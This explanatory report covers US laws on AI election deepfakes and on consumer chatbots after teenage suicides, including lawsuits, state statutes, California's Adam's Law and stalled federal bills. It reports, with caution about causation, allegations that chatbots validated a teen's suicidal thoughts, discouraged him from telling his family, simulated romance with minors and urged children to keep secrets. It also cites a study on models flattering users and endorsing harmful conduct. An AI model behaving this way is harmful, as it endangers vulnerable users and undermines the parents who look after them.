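The ruling also did less than many headlines suggested. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that AI-voice calls remained legal if callers followed the existing rules, including those on consent. The Biden message was a recording, so the act's limits on prerecorded voices were relevant even without the ruling, as they would have been for a recording of a human impressionist.

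### Two fines and an acquittal

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024, but under a different law, the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009. This law prohibits faking a caller ID to defraud or cause harm, regardless of the call's content. The agency verified 3,000 of the calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because the conduct was serious. Lingo Telecom, which had put calls onto the phone network, settled for $1 million and agreed to check its customers more carefully.

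New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer on 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 lesser charges of impersonating a candidate. A jury acquitted him of all charges in June 2025. Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* reports that the defence called the primary a meaningless straw poll because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it. The defence also argued that Kramer had not impersonated a candidate, since the message never gave Biden's name and Biden had not entered the primary.

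These arguments had little to do with AI, so older election laws may still be able to deal with deepfakes. But the acquittal does show that an existing law is useful only if it fits the facts. The FCC had a statute on false caller IDs and a caller who admitted choosing one deliberately, whereas the prosecutors had to fit their charges to a very unusual primary.

The League of Women Voters and three voters also sued Kramer, who never appeared in court. In November 2025, a federal judge ordered him to pay the voters $22,500. He refused to pay either that or the FCC's fine, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

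### How much of the state wave was already under way?

Five states had laws on election deepfakes before the call. California and Texas passed theirs in 2019, and Minnesota, Washington and Michigan followed in 2023. By the end of 2024, 21 states had such laws, counting Massachusetts, whose temporary law expired in February 2025. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) put the number at 28 by July 2025. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) counted 31 by June 2026.

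Legislators had started introducing bills on election deepfakes before the robocall, so the increase in 2024 may not have been only a response to it. MultiState's *Deepfakes in Electoral Campaigns* found that three states passed laws in 2023 and seven others introduced bills. A month before the call, Bloomberg Law's *More States to Push Laws Banning AI Election Deepfakes in 2024* (2023) reported that at least seven states would consider bills in the coming year.

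Bill dates in the *Tracker* kept by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that campaigns for these laws, suggest that some bills predated the call and others followed it. Wisconsin had a Senate bill in November 2023 and enacted an Assembly bill in March 2024. Idaho legislators had a first version in January 2024, redrafted it twice in February and passed it in March. Arizona's SB 1515 dates from February, after the call, and became part of a law that May. Six states that had no such law when the call went out had one by the end of March. Few legislatures can draft and pass a bill in ten weeks, although some can when the text is short and a neighbouring state already has one. The tracker gives no starting date for many of the 2024 laws, so the exact share that predated the call is unknown.

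Legislators in more than 20 other states considered bills in 2024 but enacted none, although voters there had heard about the robocall. Louisiana's governor vetoed two bills that June. A New Jersey bill introduced in May 2023 had not passed three years later. Even New Hampshire's legislature rejected one bill in February 2024 and sent another for study before enacting two others that summer.

The 2024 laws had other possible causes. It was a presidential election year, voice-cloning tools had become cheap, and fake sexual images of Taylor Swift appeared in the same month as the robocall. Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo (2025), in *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States*, analysed 319 state bills from 2019 to 2024 and found a surge in 2024, but their sample includes bills on sexual deepfakes as well as political ones. The robocall probably helped some bills that were already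 in progress, but it is hard to credit it with the overall increase.

### Labels and bans

*As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (Kansas Press Association, 2026) reports that 28 of the 31 states in NCSL's June 2026 count require a disclosure, while the other three (Maryland, Minnesota and Texas) prohibit certain election deepfakes even if they are labeled. California's 2024 disclosure law requires political committees to state that an ad was "generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence". Disclosure was a familiar tool because campaigns already had to put other disclosures on many of their ads, as the R Street Institute notes.

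State laws vary widely. Indiana's law covers fakes that a reasonable person would not recognise as altered, and carries civil penalties. New Mexico made it a crime to distribute deceptive media without a disclaimer. Many apply only for a fixed period before an election, such as 30 days in Texas.

Two laws from 2026 show the difference between the designs.

| | Louisiana: label | Maryland: ban |
|---|---|---|
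| What it covers | Campaign ads that falsely depict a state or local candidate | Realistic fakes of a person, used to produce materially false information |
| Does a label make the fake lawful? | Yes, unless it breaks another law | No |
| Further conditions for punishment | The ad damages the candidate's reputation or deceives voters | The person acts knowingly or recklessly, intends for example to influence a vote, and causes or intends harm to a voter or ballot petition |
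| Maximum penalty | $2,000 and two years in prison | $5,000 and five years in prison |

Louisiana's law excludes candidates for federal office, so a fake video of someone running for Congress needs no label. A separate Louisiana law requires callers who clone a public figure's voice to say so at the start of the call. This second law closely fits the New Hampshire robocall, but it came more than two years later.

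A label requirement would have done little to stop Kramer, who used someone else's phone number to disguise the source of the call and was unlikely to disclose that the voice was fake. Labelling laws mainly work on campaigns that put their names on their ads. Bans reach further but restrict more speech, and courts have struck down some.

Labels also have limited effects on viewers. The Kansas Press Association describes two experiments with 7,579 Americans, in which warnings on misleading AI images made people less likely to believe the claims. Just labeling an image as AI-generated did little to change how willing they were to share it. Kuckuk (2025) of NCSL told Vermont legislators that a label may hurt the campaign that uses it, which gives campaigns a reason to leave it off.

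### Why no federal rule followed

Before the FCC's ruling, senators from both parties had introduced a bill to ban AI content that falsely depicts federal candidates. The Senate Rules Committee approved the bill in May 2024. Some Republicans thought it was too vague and would restrict political speech, and one of them, Bill Hagerty of Tennessee, blocked an attempt to pass it by unanimous consent that summer. The Senate passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by unanimous consent a few months later. Senators may have found it easier to restrict people who make sexual images than campaign advertising, which senators use themselves.

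Before the robocall, the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, had asked for comments on deceptive AI in campaign ads. In September 2024 it declined to write a new rule and said the existing ban on fraudulently speaking for another candidate applied regardless of the technology used. That ban is much narrower than the state laws, because it mainly covers campaigns that pretend to speak for their opponents. The FEC needs four votes to make a rule, and no party can hold more than three of its six seats, so a measure that divides the parties usually fails.

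The FCC had settled the meaning of an old law in weeks, but it had a similar experience when it tried to go beyond interpretation. In 2024 it proposed requiring political ads to disclose AI-generated content and, separately, further rules on AI-generated calls. It was still developing AI rules when Donald Trump won the presidency, and the disclosure proposal did not survive the change of administration. Ramer reported in 2025 that the agency had since shown signs of loosening regulation. There were still no federal rules on AI in elections by September 2026, according to Shapanka's *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms*.

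### What deepfakes did to the 2024 elections

Campaigners feared a deepfake released days or hours before a vote, with no time to debunk it. The robocall came close to that scenario, but Biden still won the primary easily. The call may have kept some people home without changing the result, so Kramer was wrong to tell reporters that the win showed it had not suppressed turnout (Fortune, 2024).

In the wider 2024 campaign, deepfakes were less common than many people had expected. In April 2025, Kuckuk told legislators in a summary of the research that campaigns did not use them much yet. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world and found that half involved no intent to deceive. They also argued that people could have produced most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Neither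 source measured changes in votes, so small effects remain possible.

Seven more states enacted election deepfake laws in the first seven months of 2025, even though no new incident had become as famous as the robocall. By then, legislators could copy the text of a law from any of about 20 states, and Public Citizen reports that the bills had bipartisan support in every state that passed one.

### The 2026 midterms

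AI became a normal part of political advertising two years after the robocall. By May 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project had identified 33 ads made or enhanced with AI, according to its report *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*. By October 11 it had found 220, and $137 million had been spent on them, according to Raw Story's *‘Want some crack?’* (2026). About half of the ads in the May count disclosed their use of AI, but only about three in ten did by early September. The totals include harmless uses and do not show how many ads broke a law.

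In Texas, a group called Citizens for Sanity released six AI-generated ads mocking James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate. In one, a lifelike Talarico appears to call Jesus "a radical feminist", PolitiFact reported. Texas's ban covers only the 30 days before an election, and the ads came out almost six months before the November vote. In Michigan, ads showing a fist fight between candidates tested that state's law (Hermani, 2026, *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan’s new deepfake law ready?*). Some targets turned to lawyers, and Representative Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin received a cease-and-desist letter (Walker, 2026, *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats*).

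It is too early to know whether any of these ads changed votes. Five states enacted laws on political deepfakes in 2026 before the midterms: Louisiana, Maine, Maryland, Tennessee and Vermont. Massachusetts did not enact one; its House passed two bills in February, but they were stuck in the state Senate in late August, according to *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind* (Curi and Deehan, 2026).

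Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026) write in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* that election officials now worry less about fake depictions of candidates than about fake evidence of fraud. During California's June primary, someone used AI to alter public footage of ballot counting in Los Angeles County to support claims of fraud. A law that covers only false depictions of candidates would not apply to that video. Powers Gardner and Cleland would rather punish specific kinds of deception than ban a technology, because a narrow definition of the technology lets people evade the ban by switching tools, and a broad one covers ordinary editing. Maryland has added a different remedy by requiring its top election administrator to issue public corrections after credible reports of false information about voting procedures or results.

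## How did teenage suicides linked to chatbots lead to new laws?

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024, and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. Their parents blamed chatbots and sued the companies that made them. By June 2026, at least eleven states had laws on consumer chatbots. In September 2026, California named a stricter one after Raine. Congress had passed no such law by then, although a Senate committee had approved a chatbot bill 22–0.

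### What the families allege and what is established

Setzer used Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024. She described his relationship with a chatbot as emotionally and sexually abusive, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output. In May 2025 a federal judge rejected that defence at an early stage and let the case proceed as a product-defect claim, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) recounts. The parties then settled, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

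Raine used ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking his family's help and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts could be accurate, since the exchanges went on for months. No court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT caused his death.

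Both boys are known to have confided in a chatbot before they died. It is much harder to prove that the chatbots caused their deaths, because suicide usually has several causes and a teenager already in distress may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. Politicians have been less cautious about assigning a cause. *A Victory for Children*, a California Senate press release from the lawmakers who wrote the bill, states as fact that Raine died "after coaching by ChatGPT".

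Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died before Setzer, in November 2023, after months of conversations with Character.AI chatbots, but her family's lawsuit did not make national news until September 2025. In these cases, the lawsuit rather than the death was usually what Birkland calls the focusing event.

Legislators also had evidence of a wider problem. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about parents' reports that chatbots had pursued romantic relationships with children, encouraged eating disorders and told children to keep secrets from their parents.

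OpenAI and Character.AI changed their products before California's first chatbot law took effect. OpenAI announced parental controls within weeks of the Raine lawsuit, and Character.AI said in October 2025 that it would ban users under 18.

### The first laws, in New York and California

New York enacted the first rules on companion chatbots in the spring of 2025, before the public knew about Raine. California's SB 243 followed in October and was the first such law with protections designed for minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

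Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued and about three months before Raine died. Raine's death therefore cannot have inspired the bill, but his parents' lawsuit, which became public in the last weeks of the legislative session, may have helped it pass. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill almost 20 months after Setzer's death and a year after the first lawsuit, citing "truly horrific and tragic examples" of harm to young people, as quoted in CalMatters' *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids’ mental health*.

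SB 243 requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They must tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to AI, remind them to take breaks, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, dismissed the law as a "Nothing Burger".

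The group had sponsored a stronger bill, AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot unless the product was "not foreseeably capable" of harms such as encouraging self-harm. That test is very hard to meet because developers cannot predict everything a language model will write. Newsom vetoed the bill, warning that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products. But he called the interactions the bill targeted abhorrent and promised to work on another bill the next year.

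### The 2026 wave

Pluribus News' *Teen harms fuel wave of laws targeting AI companions* reports that legislators in 33 states introduced chatbot bills in 2026 or carried them over from 2025, and that six states had enacted new laws by May. Early adopters included Republican-led Idaho and Nebraska and Democratic-led Oregon and Washington. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) attributes the interest to high-profile incidents, although legislators also had two enacted laws to copy.

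By the safest count, eleven states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, list California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, New York, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives a total of twelve but names the same eleven. California and New York acted in 2025, and the other nine in 2026. Hawaii's legislature had also sent a bill to the governor, and Arizona's governor had just vetoed one. Brennen's count of 14 new laws by July 1 is higher, perhaps because Brennen defines them more broadly.

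All 49 members of Nebraska's single-chamber legislature voted for its bill on April 10, but most of the bill was about farm data. It restricts the sale of information about crops, land and livestock, and Senator Mike Jacobson introduced it for the governor, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Ag privacy, AI protections for minors approved*. Legislators added the chatbot rules from a separate bill by Senator Eliot Bostar. The vote shows that no member objected to the chatbot rules enough to oppose the whole package, but not that all 49 were eager to regulate chatbots.

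The chatbot rules in Nebraska's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026) are fairly mild. They cover most services open to the public that mainly simulate conversation, so they should apply to ChatGPT as well as Character.AI. Companies must take reasonable measures to prevent their chatbots from making statements to minors that simulate romance or emotional dependence. They also may not give minors points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep them using the service, a technique also used in gambling. Only the attorney general can enforce the rules, and civil penalties cannot exceed $500,000 per company, a small sum for the largest developers. The rules take effect on July 1, 2027.

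### What the state laws have in common

All the state laws that MultiState compared require companies to disclose that the chatbot is AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts or intent to harm themselves. Under the protocol, companies must try to refer these users to a crisis service, such as the national 988 lifeline. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend the protocol to threats against other people, and Georgia and Washington include self-harm related to eating disorders.

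The timing of the reminders differs by state. Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York and Rhode Island require one every three hours for all users. In mid-2026, California, Idaho, Nebraska and Oregon required one every three hours only for minors. Connecticut and Washington require one every hour for minors and every three hours for adults. A company could comply with all of these laws by sending everyone an hourly reminder, so such differences are irritating but manageable.

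Most of the laws also restrict what a chatbot may produce for minors, typically sexual content, simulated romance, emotional manipulation and claims to be human. They differ more on how a company should identify minors. Some require the company to estimate or verify users' ages. Others apply only when it knows, or should reasonably believe, that a user is under 18, and some apply the restrictions to everyone, which avoids age checks.

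The duties may also apply to businesses that did not build the chatbot they use. Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) warns that companies licensing a chatbot for their customers or employees may have limited knowledge of what it can do and limited control over it.

### Adam's Law

Padilla introduced SB 1119 on February 17, 2026. The Senate passed it 39 to 0 in May, and the Assembly passed an amended version 64 to 4 on August 31. Newsom signed it on September 10, 17 months after Raine's death. The same day, he signed 12 other bills to protect children online, including a four-year moratorium on chatbot toys for children under 16, as CalMatters reported.

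The law requires much more of companies than SB 243 did. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and must take reasonable steps to reduce them. By default, it must also limit children to one hour per session and two hours per day, turn off notifications, and stop the chatbot from using past conversations in new ones, though the memory rule is looser from age 16. Only a parent who has linked an account can change these settings. The daily limit applies to each company's chatbots separately, so a teenager who reaches it could switch to another company's.

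The law lists behaviour that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent, and several items resemble the families' allegations. A chatbot should not discourage a child from sharing health or safety concerns with a suitable adult, as ChatGPT allegedly did to Raine, or simulate romantic interest in a child, as Setzer's mother alleged of Character.AI. It also should not use excessive flattery or encourage a child to rely on it for emotional support. Much of this list builds on AB 1064, so most of it was ready before drafting of SB 1119 began.

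| | SB 243 (2025) | Nebraska's chatbot rules (2026) | SB 1119 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reminders for minors | At least every three hours | A constant label, or at the start and every three hours | Periodically, with no fixed interval |
| Time limits | None | None | One hour per session and two per day, unless a parent changes them |
| Age checks | None; duties apply to known minors | None; duties apply if the company knows or is reasonably certain | Required, unless the company gives all users the protections for children |
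| Alerts to parents | None | None | One of two options in an emergency; required after known serious self-harm, if practicable |
| Who can sue | Anyone injured by a violation | The attorney general | Public prosecutors, and harmed children or their parents |

The law relies on a separate California system to determine age. From 2027, a parent setting up a child's phone or computer can enter the child's age, and the device then sends apps the user's age group, which is one of four. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* notes that parents do not have to upload identity documents. This protects privacy, but a child using a device that an adult set up for their own use could easily appear to be an adult.

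Under the final text, a company that determines there is a credible and imminent threat of self-harm must either notify a linked parent or give the child a simple way to connect directly to a crisis helpline. CalMatters, however, reported that companies must alert parents. A company must not alert the parent if doing so could put the child at risk of serious harm. Once it knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of its chatbot conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant chat records for at least three years. Those records would help a family that later sued.

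Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a child has suffered actual harm, families can sue over specified duties and seek actual damages, legal costs, a court order against the company and any other relief the court thinks proper. The bill's history on CalMatters (2026) shows that legislators removed an explicit right to punitive damages, an annual public report by the attorney general and a general duty to avoid unreasonable risks to minors. Independent audits remain in the law, but the first are not due until 2029, and companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032.

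These changes may explain some of the law's broad support. OpenAI, which Raine's parents were suing, supported the law and said it combined "strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reported that other companies also tried to shape chatbot bills. In July, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill unless it was amended, and the American Innovators Network argued that it would cost startups too much.

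SB 1119 also appears to have a drafting gap. It deletes SB 243's protections for users known to be minors, apparently from January 1, 2027, but most of the replacements start on July 1. For those six months, California may have no legal requirement to remind minors every three hours that they are talking to AI. The crisis protocol, which covers users of all ages, stays in force throughout.

### Why Congress has not passed a chatbot law

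The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act 22 to 0 in April 2026. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced it in October 2025. As introduced, the bill would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors, require them to verify the ages of chatbot users, and make it a crime to offer chatbots knowing that they solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide.

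The full Senate does not appear to have voted on the Act. Unanimous committee approval does not guarantee a floor vote, because senators may advance a bill while still hoping to change it or preferring another.

Senators had many other bills to choose from. In June, the Utah Republican John Curtis and the California Democrat Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, which emphasises privacy and the role of parents, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). At the end of July, Senators Kim and Husted proposed parental safeguards and a ban on chatbots that encourage self-harm or engage children in romance, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). Days later, the Senate Commerce Committee advanced four bills on children's online safety, including the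 CHATBOT Act. Senators from both parties agreed that chatbots endangered children, but some wanted to keep minors away from AI companions and others wanted parents to supervise their use.

The House had passed its own children's online safety package by a large margin on June 29. Its differences with the Senate's bills left the outcome unclear, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

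None of these federal bills had become law by early August, and none appears to have done so since. Competition between them is the most likely reason, though leaders' private calculations may matter too. The TAKE IT DOWN Act had an easier path because the House accepted the Senate's text unchanged. In California, Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and a third legislator, Buffy Wicks, began 2026 with two parallel chatbot bills but later jointly backed SB 1119. Members of Congress had heard about the same deaths but reached no comparable agreement.

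### Could the rules hurt the teenagers they are meant to protect?

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues that many bills copy ineffective ideas from social media regulation, including age verification and blanket bans, and could cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose, who works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, prefers better parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Mullin (2026), of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* that Congress would impose a single approach on families with different needs.

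A ban would affect far more teenagers than chatbots have seriously harmed. About half of American teenagers say they have used companion chatbots, and 11 percent use them daily, according to figures cited in an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The analysis also cites research finding that users value chatbots for being always available and non-judgemental, and that chatbots often complement human relationships without replacing them. A teenager who cannot safely talk to a parent might lose a lot under a ban.

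Supporters of the laws can answer that a comforting chatbot may still do harm. According to the same research, emotional reliance on chatbots can crowd out relationships with people. A 2026 study in *Science* found that AI models endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 percent more often than people did. Even one conversation with a flattering chatbot made participants less willing to repair a conflict with another person, yet they trusted such chatbots more. Teenagers' enthusiasm for a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that it is good for them. But the study did not test whether restricting access would make teenagers safer.

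SB 1119 deals with some of these objections. It permits companies to serve minors, does not require identity documents, and makes an exception to parental alerts for children who might be in danger at home. A chatbot may still give a child suitable information about abuse or bullying. The time limits are harder to defend, because they make no exception for a child who reaches the limit while in distress.

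The law may also encourage companies to ban minors from their chatbots, the outcome Newsom vetoed AB 1064 to avoid. Most of the law's duties apply only to companies that allow children to use their chatbots. A company that bans minors must still check ages and publicly explain how it does so, but it avoids the requirements for risk assessments, default settings and audits. Smaller companies in particular may decide that teenage users are not worth the expense, as Character.AI did before any law required these measures.

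Little evidence yet shows whether any of these rules prevent suicides. Nebraska's rules and most of SB 1119's duties do not start until July 2027. The first annual reports under SB 243, due the same month, will cover how many times companies referred users to crisis services, but not whether those users got help.

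## How do victims' families and survivors influence lawmakers?

Parents whose children died after using chatbots have sued the companies, testified in Congress and watched California's governor sign a law named after one of their sons. Their influence is clearest in legislators' choice of which bills to take up and when, and harder to see in the votes, because many of these bills passed almost unanimously and some then stalled.

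### From a lawsuit to the news

Campaigns like these often start with a lawsuit, which can make private records public. Matthew Raine told senators in his *Written Testimony* (2025) that he and his wife opened their son Adam's phone expecting to find bullying and instead found his conversations with ChatGPT. By his account, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. Journalists and senators can use such a figure more easily than a parent's suspicion, and the family had it only because they had the messages.

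Companies can also keep records private. Megan Garcia testified that Character.AI's developer called her son's last messages trade secrets, so she could not read them, though her lawyers had. Mandi Furniss, a Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe, said the company had forced her into arbitration, a private alternative to a trial, by citing a contract her son had supposedly accepted at 15. The contract capped the company's liability at $100. Both accounts appear in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), the official record of the September 2025 hearing.

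A lawsuit also gives reporters a family to write about. McQue investigated how technology companies were trying to exempt key products from chatbot laws, and the article's main photograph showed Cynthia Montoya at home among pictures of her daughter, Juliana Peralta. The photograph showed readers why exemptions, a dry subject, might matter.

The Raines sued in late August 2025. Within about three weeks, the FTC had opened an investigation into chatbot companies and Matthew Raine had testified in the Senate. Insurance Journal noted that the companies had already faced months of criticism over young users, so the lawsuit was not the only cause.

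### The Senate hearing

On September 16, 2025, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley heard from Raine, Garcia and Furniss, along with a psychologist and a representative of Common Sense Media. Hawley said he had invited the companies and had personally asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to come or send someone. None of them appeared, and Hawley said they wanted to avoid accountability.

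The companies had no good option. An executive who testified would have had to defend the product beside parents who blamed it for a child's death. Because the companies stayed away, nobody at the witness table could respond to the families' claims, for example by giving OpenAI's side of Adam's conversations, as the company later did in court.

Hawley displayed chatbot messages on posters and went through them with Furniss. He also used her story against the argument that parents should simply supervise their children better. Furniss had set screen-time limits and parental controls, and her son had no social media accounts, yet he still spent months talking to the chatbots.

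Richard Durbin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, described the effect of such testimony on senators: "what was an issue far away came close to home". Two days later, Hawley cited the parents when he demanded documents from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025).

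The next month, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. They had worked on AI since 2023 and already had a general framework for regulating it, but at the hearing Blumenthal said that what the parents described demanded "action on its own as a separate issue". In *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*, published by his office, he said the Act had "directly resulted" from the two senators' work, including the hearing. The timing supports him, and the hearing seems to have led the senators to write a narrow bill separate from their general framework.

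### The parents and the GUARD Act vote

In the week before the Judiciary Committee voted on the GUARD Act in April 2026, parents held a vigil in front of the Capitol. More than 400 parents then signed a letter to senators, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns for tighter rules on large technology companies.

In the letter, the parents also took sides between competing bills. Ted Cruz and the Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz had just introduced the CHATBOT Act, which relied on "family accounts" that let parents control their children's use. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) reported that the parents did not name that bill but criticised proposals that put most of the burden on families or offered only "the bare minimum safeguards Big Tech is willing to support". OpenAI had already welcomed the Cruz–Schatz approach.

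The Raines, Garcia and Furniss attended the vote on April 30. Hawley told the families' stories again, and the committee approved the bill 22 to 0. Two senators who voted for it had doubts, according to The Fulcrum's *Senate Committee advances bill banning AI companions for children* (2026). Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, worried about the privacy and security risks of checking users' ages. Immediately after voting yes, Cruz called for changes, saying chatbots could be useful to children, for instance in schools.

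Their votes fit the idea that lawmakers find it hard to oppose a bill in front of bereaved parents. But both men may have expected to fix the bill later.

Industry groups opposed the bill. A week before the vote, the trade association NetChoice (2026) called it an assault on the First Amendment, while conceding that its purpose was to improve child safety. Hawley said in Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act* that the bill had survived a last-minute lobbying campaign. He contrasted the families with "an esoteric problem" and said, "This isn't theoretical," which sponsors of frontier-risk laws have rarely been able to say about the harms they address.

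### Putting a name on the law

The Raines also campaigned in California, where CBS News covered their appeal for "guardrails" in *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*. The legislators who wrote SB 1119 named it Adam's Law and said they had worked "side by side" with families. In the California Senate press release, the Raines called the bill a serious and much needed step forward. Maria Raine spoke at the signing on September 10, 2026. A photograph in the Associated Press' *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows her holding a picture of Adam, with a legislator on either side.

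Companies had a large part in negotiating the bill's text. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI vice president, worked with the bill's three authors, and that the talks sometimes became heated. OpenAI said Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". According to Forlini, Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the law because it does not allow users under 18, though companies that ban minors must still check ages.

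OpenAI helped shape a law named after a boy whose parents were suing the company. Naming a bill after a victim makes it awkward to vote against, but it can also make a negotiated compromise look like the family's own proposal. Companies that support such a law can benefit from the goodwill towards the family.

The campaign against sexual deepfakes relied on survivors speaking for themselves. In March 2025, Elliston Berry and Francesca Mani spoke at a discussion Melania Trump hosted at the Capitol in support of the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Berry was also the first lady's guest at the president's address to Congress that week. The Trumps' backing probably did more than the girls' campaigning to persuade House leaders, but the survivors gave Melania Trump a cause both parties could support.

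### Who organises the families, and who pays?

Some families set up their own groups. Matthew Raine testified as co-founder of the Adam Raine Foundation, and Parents for Safe Online Spaces (ParentsSOS) brings together parents who lost children to online harms. Broader organisations add numbers and staff. The National Parents Union's *NPU Applauds Bipartisan Senate Committee Vote Advancing GUARD Act* (2026) says the group has more than 1,800 affiliated parent organisations and has spent two years working with families harmed by AI products. The group also commissioned polling on what parents want Congress to do.

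Common Sense Media provided a witness at the Senate hearing and later sponsored (in California, formally backed) Adam's Law, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Signed 13 New Laws to Protect Kids From Technology* (2026). The Tech Oversight Project counted more than 60 organisations supporting the GUARD Act. The alliance did not always back a single bill. In August 2026, child-protection, privacy and parents' groups supported the Youth AI Privacy Act in a joint letter published by EPIC (2026).

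Lawyers are the other main source of help. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a private firm, and the nonprofit Tech Justice Law Project represented Garcia. Tech Justice also worked on the Raines' lawsuit with the firm Edelson. Injury lawyers commonly take a share of any settlement instead of charging fees in advance, so a family without much money can sue a rich company. The arrangement also gives law firms a financial interest in new rights to sue.

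Foundations pay for part of the campaigning. The Omidyar Network, set up by eBay's founder and his wife, helped fund the launch of the Tech Oversight Project. The Walton Family Foundation, funded by Walmart's founding family, has supported the National Parents Union, which began as an education group. These grants help explain how a few bereaved parents came to have polling, press officers and regular access to Senate offices, but they do not show that funders chose the families' demands.

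Victims' families also have links to groups concerned with advanced AI. The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns on social media and the risks of advanced AI, advised Garcia's legal team. After the Senate hearing, IAPP saw growing common ground between child-safety advocates and people working on AI safety, and reported that all five witnesses had called for some form of safety testing. Raine complained that OpenAI had squeezed months of tests on GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into one week, a complaint that a campaigner for frontier-risk laws could also have made.

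### Do families change votes or the agenda?

American legislators have named criminal laws after victims for decades. In July 1994, a neighbour with earlier convictions for sex crimes murdered seven-year-old Megan Kanka. About three months later, New Jersey passed Megan's Law, which required the authorities to tell communities about certain released sex offenders living nearby. In 2008, the criminologist Kristen Zgoba and colleagues compared New Jersey offenders released before and after the law and found no measurable reduction in repeat sexual offences.

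AMBER Alerts, which ask the public to help find abducted children, are named after Amber Hagerman, a nine-year-old whom a stranger murdered in Texas in 1996. The criminologist Timothy Griffin found that the alerts seldom appeared to rescue children from that kind of danger. Most of the apparent successes involved abductors who were relatives or acquaintances and probably did not intend to kill. Legislators had responded to a rare crime with a measure that did little to prevent others like it.

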